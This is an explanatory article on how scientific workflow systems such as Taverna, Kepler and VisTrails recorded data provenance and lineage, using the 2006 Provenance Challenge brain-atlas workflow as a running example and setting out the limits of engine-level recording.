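# Scientific workflow provenance systems and why recorded lineage was rarely used

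## Scientific workflows, provenance and the e-science programmes

A scientific workflow is an analysis written as a graph of steps with data passing between them, which a program called a workflow system runs. Between about 2005 and 2015, research groups built many such systems, mostly with public money. The best known were Taverna, Kepler and VisTrails. These systems also recorded how each result was produced. Computer scientists call this record provenance, a term from the art trade. They expected it to let scientists repeat a colleague's analysis, trace a wrong number to its cause, judge whether a result deserved trust, and see whose data it rested on.

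### Workflows in place of scripts

Scientists had long chained programs together without workflow systems. In *Taverna and myGrid*, a set of slides introducing the Taverna system, Oinn listed the usual methods in biology: cut and paste, web forms, shell scripts, file transfers and Excel. The work was slow and did not scale. Oinn called it boring, a waste of highly trained scientists, and hard to document and reproduce.

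A shell script, a text file of commands that a computer carries out in order, is often enough for a repetitive job such as reformatting every file in a folder. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (Cuevas-Vicenttín, Dey and colleagues, 2012) names scripts as the traditional tool for such jobs and treats Make, a programmers' utility for rebuilding software from its parts, as a special case of workflow automation. The case for workflow systems therefore had to rest on what they offered beyond a script, and the paper summarises that case as automation, scaling, adaptation and provenance. Scaling matters when a scientist wants to run one program thousands of times with slightly different settings, which soon produces more output than anyone can manage by hand. Adaptation means that a colleague can take a workflow, swap one step for another and use it on new data. Many of the systems let users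 draw the workflow as boxes and arrows, partly to make it easier to adapt.

The drawing is a directed graph. As Littauer, Ram and colleagues (2012), in *Trends in Use of Scientific Workflows*, describe it, the nodes are steps and the edges carry data from one step to the next. Each project had its own word for a step: a processor in Taverna, an actor in Kepler, a module in VisTrails. One execution of the workflow on particular inputs is a run, and Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues write it as an equation:

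y = M(W<sub>p</sub>(x))

W is the workflow, p the parameter settings, x the input data and y the output. M is the "model of computation", the rules that determine when each step may execute. In the simplest model, the graph has no loops and each step executes once, after all the steps it depends on have finished. Two runs of the same W on the same x may give different results if p differs, so a file holding y is hard to interpret without a record of the other terms.

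### The brain-imaging workflow

In the first Provenance Challenge, held in 2006, sixteen teams ran or simulated the same small workflow in their own systems and compared the resulting records. The workflow became the field's standard example. In *The First Provenance Challenge*, Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues describe its purpose as making a brain "atlas", an average brain computed from several people's scans. It used real scans that Denise Head and colleagues had published with a study of normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

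The workflow has fifteen steps, which the organisers called procedures, in five stages:

| Stage | Procedure | Times | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | align_warp | 4 | one anatomy image and its header; the reference image and its header | one set of warp parameters |
| 2 | reslice | 4 | one set of warp parameters | one resliced image and its header |
| 3 | softmean | 1 | the four resliced images and their headers | the atlas image and its header |
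| 4 | slicer | 3 | the atlas image and its header | one flat slice, along x, y or z |
| 5 | convert | 3 | one slice | one graphic |

The workflow begins with a reference brain and four three-dimensional scans, each with a small header file describing the image. The program align_warp compares one scan with the reference and calculates how to shift and bend it to match. It outputs this transformation as a set of numbers, leaving the scan unchanged. The next program, reslice, uses those numbers to write a new, reshaped image. Once all four brains have the same position and shape, softmean averages them into one. Then slicer cuts the average brain through the middle in each of the three dimensions, and convert turns the cuts into ordinary picture files called Atlas X Graphic, Atlas Y Graphic and Atlas Z Graphic.

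Some procedures also take settings. The organisers' Provenance Challenge page gives align_warp the option "-m 12", which selects a twelfth-order nonlinear model with 1,365 parameters for the bending. A simpler model would produce a somewhat different atlas from the same four people, and readers might not be able to tell from the pictures alone which model was used.

The organisers wanted to study provenance, so they made the computing easy. Teams could replace the real programs with dummies that accepted the right input and returned ready-made output. The Challenge page also offered the whole workflow as a 0.8-kilobyte shell script, so nobody needed a workflow system to make the atlas. But a bare script leaves a folder of files with no record of which run produced them.

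### Provenance, lineage and the provenance graph

The provenance of a painting is the documented history of its ownership, which helps a buyer establish that it is genuine and what it is worth. *Metadata and provenance management* (Deelman, Berriman and colleagues, 2010) applies the idea to computing and defines the provenance of a data product as the process that led to it, including datasets, parameters, software, hardware and even non-digital objects. Deelman and colleagues concede that provenance defined this way could reach back to the origin of time. Builders of real systems had to choose what to write down, and in practice "provenance" came to mean a record of the steps, inputs, parameters, people and times behind a piece of data.

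Lineage is the part of provenance that links a data item to the items used to make it. The lineage of Atlas X Graphic runs back through one slice, the atlas, the resliced images and the warp parameters to the original scans. The name of the person who started the run is part of the picture's provenance but not its lineage.

Prospective provenance is the plan of a workflow, such as the table above, while retrospective provenance is the record of what a run did. *Provenance trace for workflow pc1.wf01* is an example of retrospective provenance. It comes from a University of Chicago team (Ben Clifford, Ian Foster, Jens Voeckler, Mike Wilde and Yong Zhao) that entered the Challenge with software called the Virtual Data System. The trace covers one run on 12 September 2006, the day before the teams' results were due, and has fifteen entries, one per procedure. The first records that align_warp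 started at 09:44:11, ran for 4.008 seconds on a machine at a stated network address, read four files, wrote one, and finished with exit code 0, which conventionally means success. The longest step, softmean, took just under 24 seconds, and the whole run took about two minutes and eighteen seconds.

The plan and the trace do not quite match. The fourth scan went through align_warp before the third, which the plan permits because the scans do not depend on each other at that stage. The organisers' table lists only the warp parameters as input to reslice, while the Chicago trace also lists the anatomy image and its header. The trace is more plausible here, because a program can hardly reshape an image without opening it. However, the trace omits the "-m 12" setting, which is in the plan. The Chicago team wrote that their system closely integrated its run records with the workflow definitions,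 which is useful in this example because each contains details missing from the other.

The entries of such a trace form a provenance graph, a directed graph whose nodes are data items and step executions and whose edges record which execution used or produced which item. The graph of the Chicago run has 45 nodes (30 files and 15 executions), with 45 edges for reading and 20 for writing. Tracing backward from Atlas X Graphic leads through eleven of the fifteen executions to all ten original files. The other four executions made the y and z pictures. Tracing forward from any one scan leads to all three pictures. A lineage query is a question answered by tracing the graph in this way.

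Moreau and colleagues found some version of this causal graph in the systems that entered the Challenge, but the teams did not all use the same kinds of edges. Some recorded derivations, such as the conversion of one image file into another. Others recorded sequences of events, such as one program writing a file and another later opening it.

Every such record is selective. Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues express this with a second, informal equation, which can be written as T = R − I + A. The trace T is the run R, minus the observable facts I that the builders think irrelevant, plus additional information A that they think useful. The builders have to guess what somebody will later want to ask. The Chicago trace includes counts of page faults, a detail of memory management that would interest an engineer tuning the system but probably not a neuroscientist.

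### What scientists were to get from it

The literature often discusses reproduction, which covers more than one need. Deelman and colleagues point out that someone checking a finding must know which datasets were used, what kind of analysis followed and with what parameters. Someone who needs a bit-for-bit identical result must also know the hardware architecture, environment variables and software library versions, so a record that is sufficient for checking a finding can be inadequate for reproducing it exactly.

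Scientists can trace errors in both directions along the provenance graph. Cuevas-Vicenttín and colleagues describe tracing backward, where a scientist "debugs" a dataset by following its lineage back through the run. Tracing forward finds the results that a bad input affected. Suppose a technician discovers, months later, that one of the four brain scan files belongs to the wrong patient. With only three pictures, the damage is obvious, but a laboratory with several hundred runs on its disks would have to find every atlas that included the bad scan. A provenance graph covering all those runs would make that search short.

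Of the promised benefits of provenance, trust was the closest to the art-market analogy. Moreau and colleagues hoped that seeing the provenance of data would help users interpret it and judge its quality. Littauer and colleagues add that a scientist could look up which datasets and parameters a run had used and notice which it had not.

Credit received less attention. In principle, a later user could trace the lineage of an atlas picture back to the people who scanned the brains and acknowledge them. Littauer and colleagues similarly hoped that scientists who published workflows in an open repository could list them among their research contributions, since the US National Science Foundation accepted software alongside papers.

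### The programmes and the people

Programmes with broader aims funded much of this work. John Taylor, Director General of the UK's research councils, introduced the term "e-science" for research that relies on large-scale collaboration over computer networks. In its 2000 spending review, the British government gave Taylor's office £98 million for a three-year programme. The Department of Trade and Industry added £20 million, bringing the total to roughly £120 million, according to *The UK e-Science Core Programme and the Grid* (Hey and Trefethen, 2002). About £75 million of this was for large pilot projects in particular sciences, and £35 million was for a core programme of shared software. Particle physics had the most pressing need, because its new collider at CERN was going to produce petabytes of data a year. The planned infrastructure was called "the Grid" and would let scientists use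 distant computers and data stores much as they use the electricity supply.

Hey and Trefethen list fourteen Grid projects in the United States, seven funded by the National Science Foundation, five by the Department of Energy, and one each by NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They warn against comparing American and British budgets directly, because the American figures usually included a good deal of hardware, while almost all the British money paid for software.

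Taverna came out of myGrid, one of the British pilots, which Carole Goble coordinated at the University of Manchester. The project aimed to help biologists combine tools and databases scattered over the web. Addis, presenting it for one of its partners, reported that it officially started in October 2001, with £3 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, more from industry, and a staff of sixteen research assistants and nine students. The public funder's summary, UKRI's *myGrid* grant record, already combines the two purposes of workflows, which "explain how results were made" and which scientists can reuse for new problems.

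Kepler, an American project, was built on Ptolemy II, an existing framework for dataflow programs. Shawn Bowers, Timothy McPhillips and Bertram Ludäscher worked on lineage in the Data and Knowledge Systems group at the University of California, Davis, one of the groups that extended Kepler. At the University of Utah, Juliana Freire, Cláudio Silva and their colleagues designed VisTrails for exploratory work, in which a scientist keeps changing the analysis, so they set out to capture the history of the workflow as well as the history of the data. Workflow systems were the most common place to record provenance, but other groups tried recording it in the operating system, where a recorder can follow any program that reads and writes files.

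By then provenance was becoming a field of its own. *Provenance Publications*, a bibliography in the University of Southampton's web archive, lists a workshop on data provenance and derivation in October 2002. Two surveys followed in 2005. Rajendra Bose and James Frew covered lineage in scientific data processing, while Simmhan, Plale and Gannon (2005) classified existing systems by why they recorded provenance, what they described, and how they represented, stored and disseminated it. On 3–5 May 2006 about fifty people met in Chicago for the International Provenance and Annotation Workshop. During a session on standards, participants began to agree that they did not understand one another's systems well enough to standardise anything. Simon Miles and Luc Moreau of Southampton, with Wilde and Foster of Chicago, drew up the Challenge to address this. They published it on 19 June, and the teams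 met in Washington in mid-September to discuss their entries.

*Building a UK Foundation for the Transformative Enhancement of Research and Innovation*, a review of the UK e-science programme by Daniel Atkins and other members of an international panel, dates the programme's ring-fenced funding from 2001 to 2006. *Open your hearts*, in Times Higher Education, estimates that the country had put £250 million into e-science over five years. From 2006 each research council paid for such work out of its own budget, which was awkward timing for the British side because the provenance researchers were just getting organised.

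Expectations were still high. Moreau and colleagues cite a workshop report that Ewa Deelman and Yolanda Gil edited in May 2006 for the view that workflow systems would have to deliver provenance "as an integral product of the workflow", so that every run would yield its results and their history together, without extra work by the scientist. There was a sound technical reason to expect this. As Deelman and colleagues explain, a workflow system sets up the computing environment, manages the data and starts each step, so it already has most of the facts that a record needs. They also noted that when a program takes its settings from a configuration file instead of the command line, the system can automatically record which file was used, but the settings themselves are harder to capture.

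## How Taverna and Kepler recorded a run

Taverna and Kepler both recorded provenance from inside the engine, the part of a workflow system that starts each step and passes data to the next one. The engine can log when a step started, which values it took in and which it returned, but not how it produced the outputs from the inputs. A step recorded this way is called a black-box step. Scientists usually want to know what a result depends on, and working that out from the log requires a rule about which inputs affect which outputs. Taverna and Kepler needed different rules because their engines moved data differently.

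### How Taverna ran a step

Most Taverna steps called web services, which are programs on somebody else's computer that accept requests over the internet. According to *Taverna, reloaded* (Missier, Soiland-Reyes and colleagues, 2010), biologists could choose from tens of thousands of these services, and Taverna had over 4,000 active users by 2008. The paper describes Taverna 2, for which the developers rebuilt the engine to handle larger data.

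Each step in a Taverna workflow has input and output ports, and lines in the workflow diagram connect one step's outputs to another's inputs. Execution is data-driven, meaning that a step starts as soon as a data item has arrived at each of its connected input ports, not according to a central timetable. When the step finishes, its outputs travel along the lines and may start further steps. In the brain-imaging workflow, softmean would start once all four resliced images and their headers had arrived.

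Once the inputs are complete, the engine sends a request down a stack of software layers. The top layer starts a separate thread of execution for each element of a list. The next ends the execution at once if any input is an error. Below that, one layer switches to an alternative service when the usual one fails, and another repeats a failed call a set number of times. The bottom layer makes the call itself. The response then passes back up the stack, and the engine forwards it to the next steps.

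Developers could add layers to this stack, including a provenance layer that emitted audit events as the step executed. Taverna built its provenance record from these events. According to Alper (2014), in *Re-thinking Workflow Provenance against Data-Oriented Investigation Lifecycle*, the record for each execution of a step contained when it started and ended, who or what was responsible, and which data items it consumed and produced. The stack was the same whatever the step called, so the method worked even for a service whose owner did not know about Taverna.

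Taverna also recorded failures. According to the University of Manchester's 2009 entry for the third Provenance Challenge, written by Paolo Missier, Taverna treated an error as data, with its own identifier and a description of what had gone wrong. A step that received an error did not execute but passed the same error on, and the rest of the workflow continued. A scientist who found an error among the final outputs could therefore trace it back to the step where it began.

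### Values and references in Taverna

When a run produced a value, Taverna 2 stored it in a database and gave it a unique reference in the form of a URI (a web address is one kind of URI). Steps passed these references to one another, and the engine loaded a value only when a step needed it. The developers did this mainly to limit memory use, but it also suited provenance, because the lineage record could consist of short references while the data stayed in one place.

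However, a stored value might be only a pointer. Taverna's data items were simple values, such as strings and numbers, or lists of them. A large image or dataset could enter a workflow as a string containing its address. In the Manchester entry, the answer to one of the questions is the location of a data file on Missier's own computer. If Missier had later edited that file without renaming it, the provenance record would have pointed to the edited file as the input.

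### How list positions gave element-level lineage

Biologists often need to look up a list of items in a service that accepts only one at a time. If a Taverna step expected a single string but received a list of strings, the engine ran the step once for each string and collected the results in a new list. The developers called this implicit iteration because the scientist did not have to draw a loop.

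Implicit iteration also gave Taverna its most precise lineage. Missier, Belhajjame and colleagues (2008), in *Data Lineage Model for Taverna Workflows with Lightweight Annotation Requirements*, describe a run with three kinds of statement. An *xform* statement says that an execution of a step transformed certain inputs into an output. An *xfer* statement says that a value moved along a line from one port to another. A *member* statement says that a value occupies a certain position in a list. Suppose that step P expects a single value at its input X and receives the list x, which has k elements. For each position i from 1 to k, Taverna can then record:

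xform(X/x<sub>i</sub>, Y/y<sub>i</sub>, P/p<sub>i</sub>)  
member(x<sub>i</sub>, x, i)  
member(y<sub>i</sub>, y, i)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the i-th execution of P, which turned input element x<sub>i</sub> into output element y<sub>i</sub>. To find the origin of the seventh element of the output list, a program looks up which execution produced it and finds that that execution's only input was the seventh element of the input list. It can then repeat this for the previous step.

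The positions must be kept even when elements finish out of order, which happens because some services reply faster than others. Taverna's list-handling layer put the answers back in their original order before passing on the complete list. If the next step also worked on single elements, the layer could pass on each answer as soon as it arrived, so several steps could process different elements of the same list at once.

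In the Manchester entry, for example, a workflow loaded astronomical data into a database. The loading step expected one file but received a list of three, so the record contains three executions of the step, which Taverna numbered [0], [1] and [2], each linked to its own file. When the Challenge organisers asked which files had contributed to a particular astronomical detection, Taverna could return one file instead of all three.

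### One hundred items

Taverna's record loses the links between individual inputs and outputs when a service takes a whole list at once. Suppose a step receives a list of 100 protein names and returns a list of 100 descriptions. If the step expects a single name, Taverna runs it 100 times and links each description to the name that produced it, which makes 100 dependency edges. If the step expects a list, Taverna runs it once with all 100 names and has no information about which name produced which description. The record can then show only that each description may depend on every name, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible edges.

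By default, Taverna had to treat every output of a step as dependent on every input, down to the single elements of lists, unless somebody supplied more information (Missier and colleagues, 2008). This rule leaves out no input that the step received, but it can record false dependencies. If a step takes 100 names and returns 100 descriptions, the rule produces 10,000 edges, and 9,900 of them are false if each description came from only one name.

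The size of the record gives no hint of the problem. A provenance graph in which executions are nodes needs 200 edges either way, 100 for reading and 100 for writing. In one case they belong to 100 separate executions, and in the other they all meet at a single node. The record of that single execution would also look the same whatever the service did inside:

| What the step does with 100 items | Real dependencies |
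|---|---|
| Translates each item separately | 100 |
| Sorts the items | 100, but the positions no longer match |
| Replaces each number with the average of all numbers so far | 5,050 |
| Divides each number by the total of the list | 10,000 |

If a step ran 100 times, once per name, someone tracing an error in a description can follow it back to a single name. If the step ran once on all 100 names, the record links every description to every name, so one bad name casts doubt on all 100 descriptions. Later steps cannot restore the missing detail. If the next step processes descriptions one at a time, its 37th output can be traced to the 37th description, but that description still traces back to all 100 names.

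Scientists could not always avoid this by choosing steps that take one item at a time, since the owner of a service decides what it accepts. Taverna's developers also wanted to avoid overloading other people's servers, which was a reason to prefer the single call, since 100 requests are usually a heavier load than one.

Missier and colleagues therefore proposed optional annotations in 2008. A workflow's designer could declare that an output depended on only some of the inputs, that an input was a setting rather than data, or that a step matched the elements of two lists one to one. That last declaration would cut the example's 10,000 edges to 100. A sorting step could return a map of where it had moved each element. The annotations were optional because describing every service in full would have burdened designers too much, and experience had shown that such descriptions were scarce. The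 engine could not look inside a service to check an annotation, so its accuracy depended on the person who wrote it. In 2014 Alper, also at Manchester, reported that most systems outside research prototypes still linked all the outputs of an execution to all its inputs.

Alper points out that even a correct edge from input to output does not show whether the input was a search term that fetched the output or a rough version that the step cleaned up. The engine also gave every step equal weight. One workflow in the 2008 paper took a query such as "Alzheimer's disease", found article abstracts, picked out the names of proteins and linked these to diseases in a public database. Many of its other steps were "shims", small adapters that changed the format of data so that one service could read another's output. These filled the lineage record with intermediate values that would hardly interest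 a biologist.

### Kepler's actors, directors and tokens

In Kepler, the steps of a workflow were called actors. The scientist separately chose a director, the component that set the order in which actors executed and controlled how data passed between them. Data travelled in tokens, each of which wrapped one piece of data or one message. In each execution, called a firing, an actor read tokens from its input ports and then wrote tokens to its output ports. A token existed only from when one actor wrote it until the next actors read it. An actor that passed on a data object unchanged still wrote a new token, so each stage of the object's path through the workflow had its own identifier.

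In Kepler, the choice of director changed how actors executed during a run. In the simplest case, common in Grid computing, each actor fired exactly once. The synchronous dataflow director worked out the schedule before the run began, using the number of tokens each actor declared it would read and write per firing. If one actor wrote half as many tokens per firing as the next one needed, the director scheduled the first to fire twice for each firing of the second. The process network director set no schedule in advance. Each actor ran in its own thread, and its code determined how many tokens it read before writing any, while queues held the tokens in between. This allowed pipelining, in which all the actors could work at once on different items from the same stream.

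### The recorder as a listener

*Provenance Collection Support in the Kepler Scientific Workflow System* (Altintas, Barney and Jaeger-Frank, 2006) describes the Provenance Recorder, which a scientist dragged onto the canvas next to the director. The recorder was an event listener. When the workflow loaded, it registered with the ports and other parts of Kepler that it needed to follow. These parts notified it of events such as the creation of a data product or an error, and it stored what it received. At the start it also saved the workflow's definition, leaving out details such as the positions of the boxes on the screen.

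In the 2006 Challenge, Schuchardt, Stephan and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the same approach for their own recorder (*IPAW Provenance Challenge*). They called it a "passive listener", meaning it noted events without directing the run. It captured the start and stop of a run, errors, actor firings and the sending of tokens. For each input, output or parameter, it could keep the value itself, a hash (a short code computed from the value, for checking whether two values are identical), or a reference to a file.

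Scientists could adjust what the recorder listened to, which was useful because some workflows produced enormous numbers of intermediate tokens. The recorder could stop listening to an actor whose output nobody wanted to keep. An early draft design for Kepler's recorder offered four levels of detail, from the outputs of every firing down to a log of errors. Choosing a lower level saved space but limited what scientists could later learn from the record.

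Some events never reached the listener. If an actor created a file outside Kepler, Altintas and colleagues required the actor to report the file through a small programming interface, so automatic capture depended in part on the people who wrote actors.

A Kepler user guide from 2015 describes a recorder that was now on by default and wrote to a database on the user's computer. One table had a row for each firing, with its start and end times. Another had a row for each time a token was read or written, with the time, the port and the firing. Each read row pointed to the write row that had created the token, so the value needed storing only once. Kepler stored values of up to 4,096 characters directly in the row. It put longer ones in a separate table and flagged any that it had to cut short. If a token contained a file name and the file was smaller than a limit in the settings, Kepler copied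 the file's contents into the database. This protected the contents of small files against later edits better than recording only the name. The recorder worked with just three of Kepler's directors, so simulations that used the continuous-time director, for example, left no provenance.

### Why earlier inputs may not count

The firing and token tables record what each actor read and wrote, and in what order, but not which input tokens affected which output tokens. When each actor fires only once, the obvious rule is to assume that whatever an actor writes depends on everything it has read so far. This rule is no more precise than Taverna's default but is usually safe, although it can be badly wrong in a pipelined run.

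Bowers, McPhillips and colleagues show this in *A Model for User-Oriented Data Provenance in Pipelined Scientific Workflows*, using a workflow that infers evolutionary trees from DNA. The first actor aligns each group of related DNA sequences so that their matching parts line up. In the example run, it reads eighteen sequences in three groups of seven, nine and two, and writes one alignment per group. The third alignment depends only on the two sequences in its group, but under the rule that an output depends on everything read so far, it would depend on all eighteen. Across the three alignments, the rule gives 41 dependencies instead of the actual 18.

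One could instead assume that an output depends only on the tokens the actor read in the same firing. This gives the right answer for the DNA example but fails for an actor that keeps data from earlier firings. Bowers and colleagues describe one that receives temperature readings and, after each one, writes the average for the day so far. The 24th average depends on all 24 readings, but the actor read only the last of them in its 24th firing.

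One rule therefore records dependencies that do not exist, and the other omits real ones. Examining the order of events more closely does not help, because an actor that retains all its earlier inputs can produce the same sequence of one read and one write as an actor that retains none.

### Read, write and state-reset events

Bowers and colleagues' answer was to add one more kind of event. In their model the log contains a read event whenever an actor reads a token, a write event whenever it writes one, and a state-reset event whenever the actor discards what it remembers. For the temperature actor, which starts afresh at midnight, a shortened log looks like this:

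| Event | Token | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| state reset | – | 1 |
| read | reading 1 | 1 |
| write | average 1 | 1 |
| read | reading 2 | 2 |
| write | average 2 | 2 |
| … | … | … |
| read | reading 24 | 24 |
| write | average 24 | 24 |
| state reset | – | 25 |
| read | reading 25 | 25 |
| write | average 25 | 25 |

The firings between two resets form a round. An output depends on an input if the same actor read the input no later than the firing in which it wrote the output, and did both in the same round. In symbols, let c<sub>r</sub> be the firing of the read, c<sub>w</sub> the firing of the write, and c<sub>b</sub> and c<sub>e</sub> the firing numbers at two successive resets. The output depends on the input when:

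c<sub>b</sub> ≤ c<sub>r</sub> ≤ c<sub>w</sub> < c<sub>e</sub>

The resets are at 1 and 25, so average 24 depends on all of the first 24 readings, while average 25 depends only on reading 25. Over two full days, the rule gives 600 dependencies. Without the midnight reset it would give 1,176, and the extra 576 would link the second day's averages to the first day's readings.

The same three events cover less regular behaviour. A filter reads protein structures and passes on only those with good enough resolution. If it resets before each structure, the log links the third structure's output only to that structure, even though the actor had just read the second and written nothing. Another actor searches for the best evolutionary trees several times, using the same table of biological characters but a different random number each time. It resets before each search and then logs that it has read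 the table again along with the new number, so a scientist can see which random number led to which tree.

An actor with a sliding window is more awkward to record. One such actor predicts a protein's structure at one point from five neighbouring amino acids, then moves along by one. It has to reset after each output and log four of the five amino acids as read again, so the log contains five read events per output even though only one input is new. Bowers and colleagues suggested adding a "forget" event to shorten such logs.

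In the 100-item example, an actor that reads one item, writes one item and resets each time produces 100 dependencies. If its author leaves out the resets, each output appears to depend on every input read so far, which makes 5,050 dependencies in total.

The scheme's weak point was its reliance on the people who wrote the actors. Kepler could capture reads and writes automatically, but only the actor had the information needed to signal a reset. Authors had to add this signal to each actor's code, and a mistake would have produced a plausible but false lineage.

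Kepler's recorder was at one time further from the goal than the model suggests. In the bug report *Issues in inferring data lineage via the provenance recorder*, Bowers explained why even simple dependencies were hard to work out from the recorder's output. Timestamps appeared to be accurate only to the second, so in many workflows all the events had the same time. The recorder stored values but not token identifiers, so two tokens that both contained the number 7 were indistinguishable. Some basic actors seemed to be missing from the log. Daniel Crawl replied that version 8 of the database design included token dependencies, and he could not reproduce the missing-actor problem. The tables in the 2015 guide have links between tokens but no place to record a state reset, so a query that matched outputs with inputs from the same firing would still have made average 24 depend on one reading.

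### Nested collections

The UC Davis group, which included three of the reset model's developers, also reduced some of this work for people writing actors. In most Kepler workflows, data reached an actor as a flat stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream showed where one set of related items ended and the next began. In the group's collection-oriented workflows, special tokens marked the start and end of each collection, and collections could be nested like folders. Each actor declared its scope, the kind of collection it worked on. The framework called the actor whenever such a collection arrived and passed all other data along unchanged.

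The framework could infer the resets from the brackets. If an actor's scope is one folder, state left over from that folder should not affect the next, so the framework could mark the boundary without a signal from the actor. In the group's version of the brain-imaging workflow, the align_warp actor's scope was one person's scan, and it added a set of warp parameters to that scan's folder. The softmean actor averaged the scans in a larger folder.

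For the 2006 Challenge, the group ran this workflow on the standard four scans and then, in a single run, on three folders of four, three and two scans. The second run passed all nine scans through the same actors and produced three atlases. In the provenance graph, each atlas traced back only to the scans in its own folder. Under the rule that each output depends on everything read so far, the last atlas would have appeared to depend on all nine scans.

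Provenance also travelled in the data stream. When an actor added an item, it declared which existing items the new one depended on, and this declaration followed in the stream as a special token. *Provenance in collection-oriented scientific workflows*, by Bowers, McPhillips and Ludäscher, describes the same design. At the end of the run, a single file contained the inputs, the outputs and the dependencies between them, so they could not easily become separated.

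In the 100-item example, an actor whose scope was one item would execute 100 times, much as in Taverna. An actor whose scope was the whole list would execute once but could still declare that output 37 came from input 37. Taverna could not record this for a black-box step without an annotation. But programmers had to write actors for the new framework and state the dependencies correctly, and scientists had to arrange their data in suitable folders. A web service that took 100 names and returned 100 descriptions remained a black box, because the author of the actor that called it might not have known the dependencies either.

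### Outside the engine's reach

All of these models gave a better record of each step's inputs and outputs, but web services hid much besides their methods. Tim McPhillips's list of Kepler provenance use cases gives the example of searching GenBank, a public collection of DNA sequences, which can return different results on different days. The engine can log the query and the result, but it has no access to the contents of GenBank on the day of the search. Storing the result preserves the evidence but doesn't explain why a second run gave a different one. *Mining Taverna's semantic web of provenance* (Zhao, Goble and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier Taverna model that combined the engine's logs with provenance from outside data providers. This could help only where the providers kept such records and shared them.

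Databases inside a workflow could be just as opaque. In the third Challenge, the organisers asked which operations had been strictly necessary for a certain value to appear in a database table. The Manchester team answered that they could get only a simple answer from Taverna, based on the dependencies the workflow exposed. Taverna could list the steps that led to the loaded file, but not what the database had done with its contents.

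The engine also did not record everything that programs on the scientist's own computer did. McPhillips noted that these programs might write logs and temporary files that the actor never read, and that a record should include the programs' versions. Some events inside the engine went unrecorded as well. The Taverna project, later Apache Taverna, explains that its exported provenance was only as detailed as the workflow drawing. This made it difficult to include the intermediate values of a loop or temporary failures that the engine had resolved by retrying, so a value that a service returned on the third attempt looked the same as one returned on the first.

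Scientists also did much of their work before, between and after runs. A scientist might correct a spreadsheet by hand, leave out two blurred scans, or run a workflow twenty times and publish one result. The engine would log the corrected spreadsheet as an original input and would not record the missing scans. Changes to the workflow itself could also go unrecorded. Apache Taverna's *Provenance management* page states that Taverna did not capture workflow edits and that scientists were expected to track versions with file names, version-control software or a sharing website. Kepler's 2015 database had a table for changes, but it recorded only the first version of a workflow and later changes to parameter values.

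The scientist's reasons were the hardest to capture because they produced no event. Altintas and colleagues defined a run's context as who, what, where, when and why. They also described myGrid's planned "knowledge level", which was to link scientific findings to the runs that supported them. Kepler's 2015 table of runs had columns for the user, the computer, the workflow and the start and end times. It had at most an optional annotation for the run's purpose, which somebody had to write. A recorder could show that align_warp had used the option "-m 12", but not whether the scientist had compared it with simpler models or copied it from a colleague's script.

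## How VisTrails recorded changes to a workflow

VisTrails stored every edit a user made to a workflow, an approach its designers called change-based provenance. This history could show whether a scientist had tried simpler settings before choosing "-m 12".

In *Managing Rapidly-Evolving Scientific Workflows*, Freire, Silva and colleagues illustrate the need to record changes to a workflow with the example of planning radiation treatment for a patient with lung cancer. A scanner produced the data in minutes, but a specialist needed hours or days to turn them into useful pictures. The specialist often saved a few hundred files for one patient and kept track of them through file names and pages of notes. According to Callahan, Freire and colleagues in *Using Provenance to Streamline Data Exploration through Visualization*, doctors nearly always rejected the first pictures, so the specialist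 had to change the workflow and try again. The first version of VisTrails, from 2005, recorded only the steps and parameters behind each picture. By 2006 the group had added the history of changes to the workflow.

### The version tree

VisTrails stores this history as a tree. The root is an empty workflow, every other node is a version of the workflow, and each edge is the action that turned one version into the next. Typical actions are adding or deleting a step, connecting two steps and setting a parameter. The record of an action contains the change itself, its time and its parent, and the user can add a note or a name, which VisTrails calls a tag. Freire and Silva's group wrote a version f as a sequence of actions, which one reads from right to left:

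f = x<sub>n</sub> ∘ … ∘ x<sub>2</sub> ∘ x<sub>1</sub> ∘ ∅

Here ∅ is the empty workflow, and x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the actions on the path from the root to that version.

The brain-imaging workflow offers a small example. One question in the first Provenance Challenge concerned a variant that used two programs, pgmtoppm and pnmtojpeg, in place of convert. A scientist could build a simplified form of both endings with eight actions:

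| Version | Parent | Action | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | add slicer | |
| 2 | 1 | set slicer's direction to x | |
| 3 | 2 | add convert | |
| 4 | 3 | connect slicer to convert | one program |
| 5 | 2 | add pgmtoppm | |
| 6 | 5 | connect slicer to pgmtoppm | |
| 7 | 6 | add pnmtojpeg | |
| 8 | 7 | connect pgmtoppm to pnmtojpeg | two programs |

After finishing version 4, the scientist selects version 2 in the tree and starts a second branch from it. To rebuild version 8, VisTrails begins with the empty workflow and replays actions 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Version 4 remains available because VisTrails never deletes or alters a node.

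Storing actions takes less space than storing a full copy of each version because successive versions are mostly identical. If each step, connection and parameter setting counts as one item, full copies of the eight versions contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 28 items, while the tree contains eight actions. The difference grows with the size of the workflow. If a scientist changed one parameter 100 times in a workflow of 50 items, full copies would add 5,000 items, while the tree would grow by 100 actions.

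The saving is largest for someone who wants to keep every version. In the example, copies of only the two finished workflows would contain ten items, hardly more than the eight actions. Repeatedly adding and deleting steps can also produce a long list of actions for a small workflow. In 2014 two of the developers, Koop and Freire, acknowledged in *Reorganizing Workflow Evolution Provenance* that this kind of record was not always the most compact or intuitive, and proposed algorithms for reorganising it.

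A version tree that shows every edit soon becomes hard to read, so by default VisTrails displays only important versions, such as those the user has tagged. Three short strokes across a line show where it has hidden other versions.

Because nodes never change, two people can work on separate copies of a tree and later merge them by adding each other's nodes. But if both copies have new actions numbered 10 to 12, VisTrails has to renumber one set in the shared copy. Callahan and colleagues gave each user's copy a table matching old numbers to new ones, so that a third person who had copied the old numbers could keep using them.

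### Three layers of provenance

*Tackling the Provenance Challenge One Layer at a Time* (Scheidegger, Koop and colleagues, 2007) divides VisTrails' records into three layers. The workflow evolution layer is the version tree. The workflow layer contains each version's definition, or prospective provenance. The execution layer logs runs, or retrospective provenance, and each entry points to the version that ran.

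Keeping the layers separate avoids repetition. If a scientist runs one version 100 times, the log needs entries for 100 runs, but VisTrails stores the names of the steps and their parameters only once. Some other systems saved these details again every time a step ran.

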